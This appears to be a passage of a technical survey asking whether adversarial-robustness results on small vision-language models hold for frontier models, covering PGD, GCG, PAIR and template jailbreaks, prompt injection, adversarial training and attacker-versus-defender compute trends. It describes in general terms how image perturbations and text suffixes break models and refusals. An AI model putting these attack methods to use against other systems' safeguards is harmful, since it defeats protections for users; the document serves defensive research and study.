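# Adversarial robustness at frontier scale: do findings from small vision-language models carry over?

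## What adversarial robustness means, and why it is mostly measured on small models

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read scanned documents and answer questions about charts or screenshots. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps working as intended when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. The most studied alteration is a pattern of pixel changes too faint for a person to notice.

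Most published measurements of adversarial robustness in VLMs come from models that anyone can download, with about 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts). Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date, are usually much larger and closed. Customers send inputs to the developer's servers and get answers back, without access to the weights. It is unclear how many findings from small open models hold for frontier models, and the answer depends a good deal on what "scale" and "finding" mean.

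### How a vision-language model is built

Most open VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a projection converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. Much of the robustness literature works with LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). Its vision encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. For an image $X_v$ and an encoder $g$, LLaVA computes

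$$Z_v = g(X_v), \qquad H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights. The vectors in $H_v$ have the same length as the language model's word vectors, so the language model (Vicuna, in this case) can process image and prompt as one sequence. Liu and colleagues trained the system in two stages. They first fitted $W$ alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then updated $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. The CLIP encoder stayed frozen throughout. Later versions replace the matrix with a small neural network, but *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a recent guide to VLMs, still presents the same minimal template.

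If a perturbation corrupts the frozen encoder's output, the language model starts from the wrong vectors. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared the visual features of images before and after an attack. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the cosine similarity was 0.53 (1 means the features point in the same direction). It was about 0.95 when the encoder and the VLM were both trained against attacks. If most of the damage happens in the encoder, attaching a much larger language model to the same encoder might change robustness little.

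Some frontier models may not follow this template, though. The LLaVA recipe uses late fusion, in which the developer trains a language model on text and adds images afterwards. In early fusion, the training data includes images from the start. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage for late fusion over early-fusion models that use no image encoder. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, trained models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters and found that late fusion's advantage on image data shrinks roughly with the square root of model size, while its disadvantage on text stays the same. At that rate, a model 100 times larger keeps a tenth of the advantage, which gives developers of large models a reason to prefer early fusion. All of the models Liew and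 colleagues trained kept a pretrained encoder, so an early-fusion model may still have one.

Outsiders mostly cannot check which design a frontier developer chose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on what they disclose. Google, OpenAI, xAI, Amazon, Mistral and Midjourney received no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes size, components and architecture.

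### Perturbations, budgets and attackers

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, computed so that the model errs on x + δ. "Small" is usually defined by a perturbation budget ε, which caps the change to each pixel value ($\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$). Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every pixel in the image, as long as each value moves up or down by at most 8 levels.

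Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular output, such as a false caption the attacker chose or the opening words of an answer the model should refuse to give. Against a VLM, both use the loss, which is high when the model assigns low probability to a given text. An untargeted attacker raises the loss on the correct answer, and a targeted attacker lowers it on the chosen text. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker reaches the goal, and studies define that goal differently.

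The attacker's knowledge of the model makes a large practical difference. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a change in each pixel. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor gradients, and may see only the model's text output. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that work under these limits. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on an accessible model, called a surrogate, and sends the resulting image to the target. Zhao and colleagues used CLIP and the related model BLIP as surrogates and transferred the images to VLMs including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Crafting an image took under a second. In a query attack, the attacker sends many slightly different copies of an image to the target, measures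 how close each answer is to the desired text, and estimates the gradient from the differences.

Transfer attacks work better when the surrogate and target models resemble each other, as Zhao and colleagues point out. Because it is unclear how frontier models process images, it is also unclear how well attacks made on CLIP should transfer to them.

### One step of projected gradient descent

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for image classifiers. Its update is

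$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after t steps, $L$ is the loss of a model with weights θ on the correct answer y, and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, +1 or −1, and α is the step size. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection Π moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value.

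*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses PGD with ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps. With these settings, a pixel with value 120 can range from 112 to 128. PGD usually starts from a random point inside this budget, say 127. If the gradient at this pixel is +0.03, a brighter pixel would raise the loss, so the step adds 2 and takes the value to 129. That is one level outside the budget, so the projection sets it back to 128. If the next gradient is −0.001, the step subtracts 2 and the value falls to 126. Both steps have length 2 before projection, although the second gradient is thirty times weaker, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign.

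PGD does this to all pixel values at once. The encoder that Malik and colleagues used takes images of 336 by 336 pixels with three colour channels, so each step involves 338,688 values. To compute the gradients, the attacker runs the whole model forward to the answer, then traces the loss back through the language model, projection and encoder to the image. This requires the weights, and each step takes about as much computation as a training step on the same input.

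PGD searches for a damaging perturbation and can miss the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from small classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two datasets of tiny images, so applying it to VLMs requires some care. Malik and colleagues tested a LLaVA model with FARE, a defence that fine-tunes the CLIP encoder on attacked images. Under one run of an improved PGD at 8/255, the model's captions scored 39.0 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with captions written by people. Under a stronger attack, which used several reference captions and attacked the surviving images again, the score fell to 13.0. The model and budget were the same in both tests, so a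 robustness figure means little without a description of the attack used.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training is the main defence that changes the model itself. The idea is to train on the worst input an attacker could have produced, instead of the original. Mądry and colleagues framed this as a min-max problem. For n training images $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, it reads

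$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The inner maximum over $\delta_i$ is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for a given image. The outer part is training, which chooses weights θ to minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the training images. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images against the current weights, updates the weights on the perturbed images, and repeats. Old perturbations can't be reused, because they no longer give the highest loss once the weights have changed.

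If the worst-case loss is small, no perturbation within the budget can do much harm. This guarantee applies only to perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$, and its reliability depends on how close PGD comes to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues' best networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried.

The same formula applies to a VLM if L is the loss on the whole written answer, given an image and a prompt. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA this way, with three PGD steps per image and a budget of 4/255.

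### What "scale" can mean

When someone claims that larger models are more robust, or no more robust, the claim could refer to at least six different quantities.

Three of them belong to training: the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation spent. These are related. A common rule of thumb puts a language model's training computation at 6ND operations, for N parameters and D tokens (word fragments) of text, or about 4 × 10²² for a model with 6.7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. But they can have separate effects on robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues varied model size and dataset size independently. They also varied data quality, because a network trained on poor synthetic images gains less from having more of them. Outsiders cannot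 separate these causes for closed models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training data and training compute among the subjects on which companies are most opaque.

A model can also use more computation when it answers, by writing out a longer chain of reasoning first. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, tested whether this protects VLMs against attacked images. Longer reasoning helped models that already had some robustness from adversarial training and did little for the others. An open reasoning model built on a 20-billion-parameter language model gained almost nothing from it until the researchers made the model's vision encoder robust, and then gained a lot. They also tested models of 72 and 90 billion parameters and concluded that model size did not explain the pattern.

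Attack compute is the computation an attacker uses to find an adversarial input, and measuring it can change how a result is interpreted. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares text-only Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters under GCG, a gradient-based search for text that breaks a model's refusals. Attack success rates were similar across sizes, which alone would suggest that size makes no difference, but breaching the larger models took up to 20 times as much computation.

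Finally, a deployed frontier model comes with safeguards, such as hidden instructions and filters that screen inputs and outputs. If a large commercial product withstands an attack that breaks a small open model, the reason may be that a filter caught the image, in which case the result would be no evidence of how robust the larger network is.

### Why researchers work with small open models

The first reason is that PGD and adversarial training need gradients, which researchers cannot get from closed models. Several groups have still run transfer and query attacks on closed models, but a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, since a white-box attacker might have succeeded on the same image.

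The second reason is compute. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA on eight A100 graphics processors, which is within reach of a university group. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes and fit on one such processor. A 90-billion-parameter model needs 180 gigabytes for its weights alone. Even with small models, researchers limit their tests. Malik and colleagues used 500 images per dataset for most tests but only 25 for their longest attack, which ran for 10,000 steps for each of three target captions per image. That attack took 750,000 gradient steps for one model at one perturbation budget.

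Closed models also change, and they disappear. Zhao and colleagues chose open models so that others could reproduce their results, and later evidence supports the choice:

- *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) is an audit of its own earlier measurements. Of the fifteen models originally named, ten were no longer available by 17 August 2026, about two months after the measurements ended.
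- *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracks GPT models on one prediction task for 18 months. A single update shifted the error substantially within a day.
- The name in a program's request may be a moving alias. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) warns that the weights, the prompts and the safety filters behind an alias can all change without notice.

Even a model with open weights can change during a study if someone else runs it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 detected changes across 189 commercial endpoints monitored hourly for more than four months, and 34 of those changes affected open-weight models. A researcher who wants a fixed target has to download the weights and run the model, which is again limited by available compute.

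These are good reasons for studying small models, but they don't justify extending the results to large ones. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) call this step the surrogate fallacy, which means drawing conclusions about one model from tests on another that does not represent it. They found it in more than a fifth of the 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security that they reviewed in *Chasing Shadows*. They argue that claims that cross model sizes or families generally need experimental support.

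### Three kinds of conclusion that scale could overturn

The simplest kind of conclusion is about how vulnerable a model is. Malik and colleagues tested a LLaVA model with its ordinary CLIP encoder. It scored 121.3 on captions for clean COCO images, 12.9 under attack at a budget of 4/255, and 1.6 under their strongest attack at 8/255. A larger model might do better or worse under the same attacks.

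Other studies rank models, and a ranking can hold at larger scale even if attack success rates change. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of images against small model A and on 60% against small model B. If the rates for their larger versions are 50% and 20%, B is still the safer choice. If they are 50% and 55%, the ranking has flipped. Rankings also depend on the measure. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compares LLaVA with Llama 3.2 Vision under PGD, and the model with the lower accuracy on clean images was relatively more robust. A model that falls from 80% to 40% accuracy still gives more correct answers than one that falls from 60% to 36%, but it has lost a larger share of its accuracy. Since larger models tend to start from higher clean performance, the choice between measuring accuracy under attack and measuring the share of accuracy lost could decide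 which size looks more robust.

Testing a defence means comparing the same model with and without it under the same attack, and measuring any loss of clean performance. Malik and colleagues found that the result can depend on how the model's image encoder was trained beforehand. When they applied adversarial training to a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, its average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its performance under the strongest attack dropped to zero. When they started from an encoder that had already gone through large-scale adversarial training, the same procedure raised accuracy on questions about attacked images from 25.9% to 30.2%, and clean accuracy fell only from 51.9% to 49.4%. Both models had a 7-billion-parameter language model, and their encoders were the same size, so the encoder's training history alone decided whether the defence helped.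 It isn't obvious what the equivalent starting point would be in a frontier model with no separate encoder.

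## Experiments that vary model size and hold the rest fixed

The most direct way to learn how size affects robustness is to attack several sizes of the same model in the same way. Researchers have done this fairly thoroughly for text-only language models but hardly at all for VLMs. The text results still matter because a VLM's answers come from the same kind of language model. They also include a large test of whether adversarial training works better or worse as a language model grows.

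### Ten sizes of the same language model

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked two families of open language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia comes in ten sizes, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so the models differ in little besides size. They tested Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is more capable and closer to what companies deploy, but its training is less transparent. They tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and left out the 72-billion version because they lacked the compute.

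Six of the seven tasks were classification tasks. For each of these, Howe and colleagues replaced the model's output layer with one that picks a label, then trained the model on 20,000 examples of the task. In Spam, the model judges whether an email is spam, and in IMDB, whether a film review is positive. In both Helpful and Harmless, it picks the conversation in which an AI assistant behaves better. In PasswordMatch, it judges whether two strings are equal, and in WordLength, which of two words is longer. The seventh task, StrongREJECT, measures whether Qwen2.5 models still refuse harmful requests under attack, with GPT-4o judging the answers.

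The researchers preferred classification because it allows a fair comparison between models of very different sizes. They counted an attack as successful only if the model answered correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. Even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of clean emails correctly, against 99% for the largest, so the attacks targeted nearly the same emails for both. By contrast, on StrongREJECT, the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused only about 56% of the harmful requests before any attack, while the largest refused 98%.

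All three attacks add a meaningless string to the prompt, normally at the end:

- RandomToken tries random strings of ten tokens until one works or the budget runs out.
- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) also uses ten tokens. At each step it computes gradients to shortlist promising replacements for single tokens, tests 128 candidate strings on the model and keeps the best. This requires the weights.
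- BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one token at a time, keeping the seven best partial strings at each step. It needs no gradients.

Of these attacks, GCG is the most similar to PGD. The main difference is that GCG has to test many token swaps, because a token can only be replaced with another token, not moved slightly in the direction of the gradient as a pixel value can.

### Without safety training, size helps on some tasks only

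On IMDB, larger models seemed much more robust. GCG succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost 100% of the time and against the 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. But on Spam, the success rate was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million, and on WordLength, size made no difference.

The Qwen2.5 results were similarly mixed. Larger models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. The differences between sizes were also smaller than for Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that the training data also matters, since larger models generated much of the data used to train Qwen2.5. If that's right, a small model can gain some robustness from training on a large model's output, and parameter count predicts robustness less well in recent model families than in older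 ones.

These success rates can be compared between model sizes within a task, but not across tasks. GCG ran for ten steps on IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch and for two on the others, because a fixed number of steps would have pushed the success rates on some tasks to 0% or 100%.

The exception was StrongREJECT, where robustness rose with every increase in Qwen2.5 model size. Unlike the classifiers, these models had already gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones learned more from it. Their adversarial training results make that plausible, but they did not test it by varying the amount of safety training.

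The pattern also doesn't extend to every attack on models that follow instructions. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is supposed to treat as data. The attack worked on 37.1% of prompts with Qwen2.5 at 3 billion parameters, 47.0% at 7 billion and 42.5% at 14 billion. The 14-billion model ran with compressed weights, so its result may not reflect size alone. With Llama 3.1, at 8 billion parameters, the attack worked on 27.1%. The gap between that model and the similar-sized Qwen2.5 model is about twice the largest gap between Qwen2.5 sizes.

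### More attack compute works at every size

The attacker's side of the experiment gave much cleaner trends. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the computation spent on an attack, Howe and colleagues describe the relation as

$$\log_{10}\left(\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right) = a \log_{10}(\kappa) + b$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and a measures how much the attacker gains from extra compute. Suppose a is 0.5 and an attack works 1% of the time. Using 100 times as much compute multiplies the odds by 10, which raises the success rate to about 9%. Another factor of 100 raises it to about 50%. Under this equation, a robust model has a low a or a low b, and the success rate at one compute budget isn't enough to distinguish the two.

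Attacking a larger model takes more total compute because every attack step runs the model. To remove this effect, Howe and colleagues divided attack compute by the compute used to pretrain the same model. All Pythia sizes saw the same amount of text, so a given number of attack steps uses the same fraction of pretraining compute at every size. Even by this measure, larger models were usually harder to attack, and *a* was often lower. Larger Pythia models needed more attack steps. Qwen2.5 models needed about the same number at every size, so attacking a larger one took more compute mostly because each step did.

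### Adversarial training of larger language models

Howe and colleagues used the min-max scheme for adversarial training, with GCG as the inner attack. In each round, they attacked 200 new examples using the current weights and added them to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. They increased GCG from 8 to 64 steps during training because an attack with a fixed number of steps soon stopped working. The study covered Pythia up to 11.6 billion parameters but Qwen2.5 only up to 7 billion.

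On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training brought the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or improved. By contrast, the LLaVA model that Malik and colleagues trained from an ordinary CLIP encoder lost almost half its clean caption score. Sorting emails while ignoring a ten-token suffix is a much narrower problem than describing any image under any perturbation within a budget, so the text result may be a poor guide to how much clean performance a VLM loses when it is made robust.

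Larger models were more sample-efficient, needing fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness, but less compute-efficient. Each round takes about ten times as much compute on a model ten times larger, so the larger model would have to finish in a tenth of the rounds to match the smaller model's total compute, and the reduction in rounds was smaller than that. Large models that started out more robust stayed more robust, but adversarial training did not widen the gap.

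Howe and colleagues wanted to use similar amounts of compute on every model size, so they trained the smallest Pythia models for 60 rounds and the largest for only five. The curves for large models therefore cover only the early part of adversarial training, and it's unclear how they would continue.

Training against GCG also protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack. Training against RandomToken gave small models some protection against GCG, reducing its success rate from above 95% to below 75%, but larger models gained less. The researchers suggest that small models learn a crude rule against strange suffixes, and that larger models already had something at least as good.

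The position of the string made a bigger difference. When Howe and colleagues moved it from the end to a point 90% of the way through the prompt, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on Spam, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put the string at the start of the prompt, no model size stayed reliably robust, though they ran that test with only one random seed. These results suggest that scale helps adversarial training protect against attacks similar to the one used in training, but not against very different ones. A large VLM trained against one kind of image perturbation could likewise remain vulnerable to a patch or to text written into the image.

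### The offence-defence slope

Since both sides gain from more compute, Howe and colleagues asked who gains faster. Let D be the compute a developer spends on adversarial training, and let A be the compute an attacker then needs on a single input to reach a 2% success rate. If both axes are logarithmic, the trend for each model size is roughly a straight line,

$$\log A = s \log D + c$$

where s is the offence-defence slope. At s = 1, doubling D forces the attacker to double A. For every model size they studied, the slope was below 1.

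With an illustrative slope of 0.8, if the developer doubles D, the attacker has to spend $2^{0.8}$ = 1.74 times as much to keep the same success rate. After ten doublings, the developer spends 1,024 times as much and the attacker only 256 times as much. To double the attacker's spending, the developer has to multiply D by 2.38. So a developer who keeps the same model size has to increase spending faster than the attacker does to hold the success rate steady, at any level of spending.

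But the lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, so the same D gives a higher A. A developer who increases model size along with adversarial training moves from one line to the next, and the path across the lines can be steeper than any single line. Suppose a larger model raises A by a factor of 1.58 at the same D. Doubling D as well then multiplies A by about 2.75 (1.74 × 1.58), so A grows by a larger factor than D. This is why Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually have the advantage if the trend continues.

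Part of that upward shift would occur even if larger models were no more robust. If a model ten times larger needed exactly as many training rounds and attack steps as the small one, both D and A would rise tenfold. With a slope of 0.8, this alone would raise the line by a factor of $10^{1-0.8}$, the 1.58 used above. The larger Pythia models also needed more attack steps, so this effect doesn't explain the whole shift in the study. But the comparison leaves out that an attacker may have more to gain from breaking a larger model.

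D covers only adversarial training. It excludes the compute used to pretrain the larger model, which is fair if the developer wanted that model anyway but misleading if the developer built it for robustness. However, the developer spends D once, while A is the compute for one attempt on one input. In the Spam results for Pythia, an attack using a millionth of pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time afterwards. That training used a hundred-thousandth of pretraining compute, about as much as ten such attacks.

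The slope was also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. However, Howe and colleagues point out that GCG is an inefficient way to generate training examples, and that perturbing a model's internal vectors directly takes less compute and might improve the slope. The finding that attackers gain faster at any fixed size held throughout, so I put more weight on it than on the forecast for larger models, which is extrapolated from text classifiers of at most 12 billion parameters.

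### Counting what an attack costs

*Risk Under Pressure* also considers how much computation attacks need, this time against models that have gone through safety training. Its main measure is the average computation an attacker has used per prompt by the time half of the prompts have produced a harmful answer. This includes every run of the target model, any gradients, any helper model that rewrites prompts, and a judge model that checks each answer. The study compares GCG with two attacks that need less computation. The template attack picks from eight ready-made disguises, such as a role-play or an encoded version of the request. The rewriting attack, PAIR, uses a second language model to revise the prompt after each refusal. Each attack had up to ten steps per prompt.

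The results for Qwen2.5 on HarmBench, a set of 200 harmful requests, are below. Compute is in trillions of operations, and success rates are after ten steps.

| Model size | GCG: cost | GCG: success | PAIR: cost | PAIR: success | Template: cost | Template: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.0 | 99% | 15.5 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3B | 173.7 | 81% | 33.9 | 97% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7B | 399.7 | 73% | 38.9 | 97% | 22.8 | 94% |

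From the smallest model to the largest, the compute needed for GCG grew 20-fold, while the template attack's grew only 2.8-fold. Success rates stayed similar for the two attacks that need little compute, but GCG's fell from 99% to 73%, so the larger models resisted it better within ten steps.

Most of the factor of 20 comes from model size, because the 7-billion-parameter model is about 15 times larger and each step takes proportionally more compute. That leaves a factor of only about 1.3 for any extra resistance. The factor of 2.8 is smaller than it would be without the judge, which has 8 billion parameters whichever model is under attack and so adds a fixed amount of compute. It seems safe to conclude that, at least in this range, an attacker whose method needs little compute has little reason to care about the model's size.

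Training affected the template attack's success rate more than model size did. The study also tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model released at several stages of training. The attack succeeded on 50% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after further training on preferences, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Its success rate varied by only five percentage points across a 15-fold range of Qwen2.5 model sizes.

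A transfer attack avoids the compute needed to run a large model. Strings computed with GCG on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded against the newer 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 15% of requests. More steps on the small model did not raise this rate much.

On an input of the same length, a PGD step on an image takes about one-fortieth of the compute of a GCG step. By the study's formula, one GCG step takes about as much compute as 131 forward passes through the target, mostly because GCG tests 128 candidate strings. A PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass, which together take about as much compute as three forward passes. A larger model therefore has to be much harder to fool with images before compute alone deters attackers.

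### LLaVA with a larger language model

The cleanest size comparison for VLMs covers just two sizes. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) attacked two versions of LLaVA, one built on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna language model and the other on the 13-billion-parameter model. Both used the same CLIP encoder at 336 by 336 pixels. The strongest attack was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run for 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on 1,000 examples per dataset. COCO and Flickr30k test captioning, scored by CIDEr, and the other datasets test question answering about images, scored by percent accuracy.

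| Dataset | 7B, clean | 7B, attacked | 13B, clean | 13B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 119.0 | 12.5 | 123.7 | 7.0 |
| Flickr30k | 77.2 | 7.2 | 77.6 | 4.4 |
| OK-VQA | 59.2 | 15.7 | 62.9 | 23.1 |
| TextVQA | 36.7 | 8.1 | 40.0 | 10.5 |
| VizWiz | 39.9 | 9.3 | 41.2 | 7.5 |
| VQAv2 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 75.4 | 33.6 |

Without an attack, the larger model did better on every dataset. Under attack, it did better on three and worse on three, including both caption datasets. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that a larger language model doesn't improve robustness. They suggest the reason given earlier for LLaVA-type models, that the attack corrupts the encoder's output and the language model can't repair it.

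That explanation fits the numbers, but others might too. The 13-billion model scored higher on OK-VQA under Auto-PGD (23.1) than under ordinary PGD (15.7), although Auto-PGD is supposed to be the stronger attack. The attack probably fell well short of the worst case on that dataset, so the larger model's apparent lead there may not be real. The size difference, a factor of less than two, is also small compared with the range in the Pythia experiments. There, comparing two neighbouring sizes on Spam could have favoured either the larger or the smaller model.

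### Encoders and image resolution

If the damage happens in the encoder, the encoder's size and training should matter more than the language model's. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also built VLMs with four different encoders and the same 7-billion-parameter language model. Under a single-step attack, CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on large collections of captioned web images, held up better than DINOv2 and an encoder trained on ImageNet. On COCO, CLIP and SigLIP kept scores of about 94, against 82 and 69 for the other two. Under Auto-PGD, a stronger attack, most of this difference disappeared, and all four fell to between 2 and 7.

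Higher image resolution gave mixed results. With CLIP, going from 224 to 336 pixels per side raised the COCO score under Auto-PGD from 6.3 to 12.5, but accuracy on VQAv2 fell slightly. With SigLIP, going from 224 to 384 pixels made little difference. Higher resolution also gives the attacker more pixel values to change, with more than twice as many at 336 by 336 as at 224 by 224.

Adding a second encoder also makes a VLM larger, and it can leave the model just as vulnerable. Bhagwatkar and colleagues combined DINOv2 with CLIP and perturbed only DINOv2's input image. Although CLIP received the clean image, the COCO score fell from 113.8 to 6.0. With SigLIP as the second encoder, it fell from 125.9 to 25.2, so the clean encoder helped somewhat in that case.

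These comparisons change the encoder's training along with its size. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tests one encoder family, DINOv2, at 21, 86 and 300 million parameters on finding matching photographs. Without the defence, every attack at a budget of 3/255 reduced the retrieval score to below 1.6% at all three sizes. The defence, dithering, reduces the number of colour levels in an image and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. With it, the score under one strong attack was 72% for the small encoder, 83% for the middle one and 89% for the large one. The larger encoders were therefore just as vulnerable without dithering, but dithering protected them better. However, the attack didn't account for the dithering, and one that did might do much better.

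*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that failure rates fall as image models grow. However, its average covers random noise, masks and natural changes in images, which are easier to withstand than perturbations computed against the model.

### LLaVA against Llama 3.2 Vision

Comparisons between families are more common, but they can't isolate the effect of size. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* compares LLaVA-1.5-13B with Llama 3.2 Vision, and neither is clearly the larger-scale model. LLaVA has the bigger language model, with 13 billion parameters against 8 billion, but Llama has the bigger encoder and a more elaborate connection between encoder and language model. Meta also trained Llama on about 6 billion image-text pairs, while LLaVA's training used fewer than a million.

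The study ran PGD on 500 questions from VQAv2. At a budget of 8/255, LLaVA's accuracy fell by 8.4 percentage points and Llama's by 9.8, a difference well within the sampling error of 3 to 4 points. Llama looked more robust only at larger budgets. At 128/255, where the changes to the image are plainly visible, LLaVA lost 20.0 points and Llama 5.4.

Even this comparison is hard to interpret. Llama answered only 42.8% of the clean questions correctly, while Meta reports 75.2% on the full dataset, and the study attributes most of that gap to its own set-up. A model with low clean accuracy has fewer correct answers to lose. At 8/255, Llama lost 23% of its clean accuracy and LLaVA lost 10%, so the gap between them is much wider in relative terms than it is in percentage points.

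The attack also seems to have been weak. LLaVA still answered 79.0% of questions correctly at 8/255, whereas the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA that Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked fell to 33.6% on the same dataset at the same budget, although the newer study scored answers differently, accepting partial matches. LLaVA still scored 51.4% at a budget of 255/255, which lets an attacker replace the image with any other. An attack that leaves accuracy this high can't show which architecture is more robust.

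### Several sizes of one VLM family

The open VLM families Qwen-VL and InternVL come in several sizes, so they would suit an experiment like the one on Pythia. No published study appears to have run a white-box image attack across the sizes of either family. Doing so would be moderately difficult in practice, since the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes. White-box studies more often test one size from each of several families. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), for example, attacks the encoders of four small VLMs, and it tests Qwen2.5-VL only at 3 billion parameters.

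Some attacks, black-box and otherwise, have been tested at several model sizes, with mixed results on how size affects robustness. *ChronoPatch* (2026) describes an attack that wastes the operator's time and energy by making a model write far too much. It lengthened the answers of Qwen3-VL by 183% at 2 billion parameters, 172% at 4 billion, 133% at 8 billion and 110% at 32 billion. The effect shrank with each increase in size but was still large at 32 billion.

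*On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) found that the larger of two BLIP-2 models was more sensitive to changes in the frequency content of images. These changes shifted the model's judgement of whether an image was authentic by about 1.1 for the 6.7-billion-parameter version and about 0.2 for the 2.7-billion-parameter version. With only two sizes, it's hard to call this a trend.

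*Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) also reports that larger models tend to be more vulnerable to misleading text written into an image. It tested Qwen3.5 at 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and one of the two larger models had the highest attack success rate in seven of ten settings. If size made no difference, one of those two would have the highest rate in about two thirds of the settings anyway, so this count is not evidence of a trend.

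Natural image damage is a useful comparison because it isn't tailored to a particular model. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests VLMs of 4 to 30 billion parameters on noise, blur, flipped images and similar changes. Qwen3-VL had a severe failure rate of 3.8% at both 4 and 30 billion parameters, while InternVL3.5 had a rate of 9.8% at 4 billion. Model family mattered more than size, as it did for prompt injection in text.

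*Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) covers the widest range of model sizes for perturbed images. With 1,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 32/255, the attack succeeded on 47.4% of images against Qwen2.5-VL at 72 billion parameters and on 21.0% at 7 billion. The Llama 3.2 models showed a similar pattern. But the attack works by showing the target model two candidate images and asking which is closer to the attacker's goal, and a more capable model gives better answers, which helps the attacker. The 3-billion version of Qwen2.5-VL always picked the first image, even after the researchers swapped the two. PGD uses gradients instead of the model's answers, so the higher success rate at 72 billion parameters is little guide to how that model would fare against PGD.

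## Theory and scaling laws for robust image classifiers

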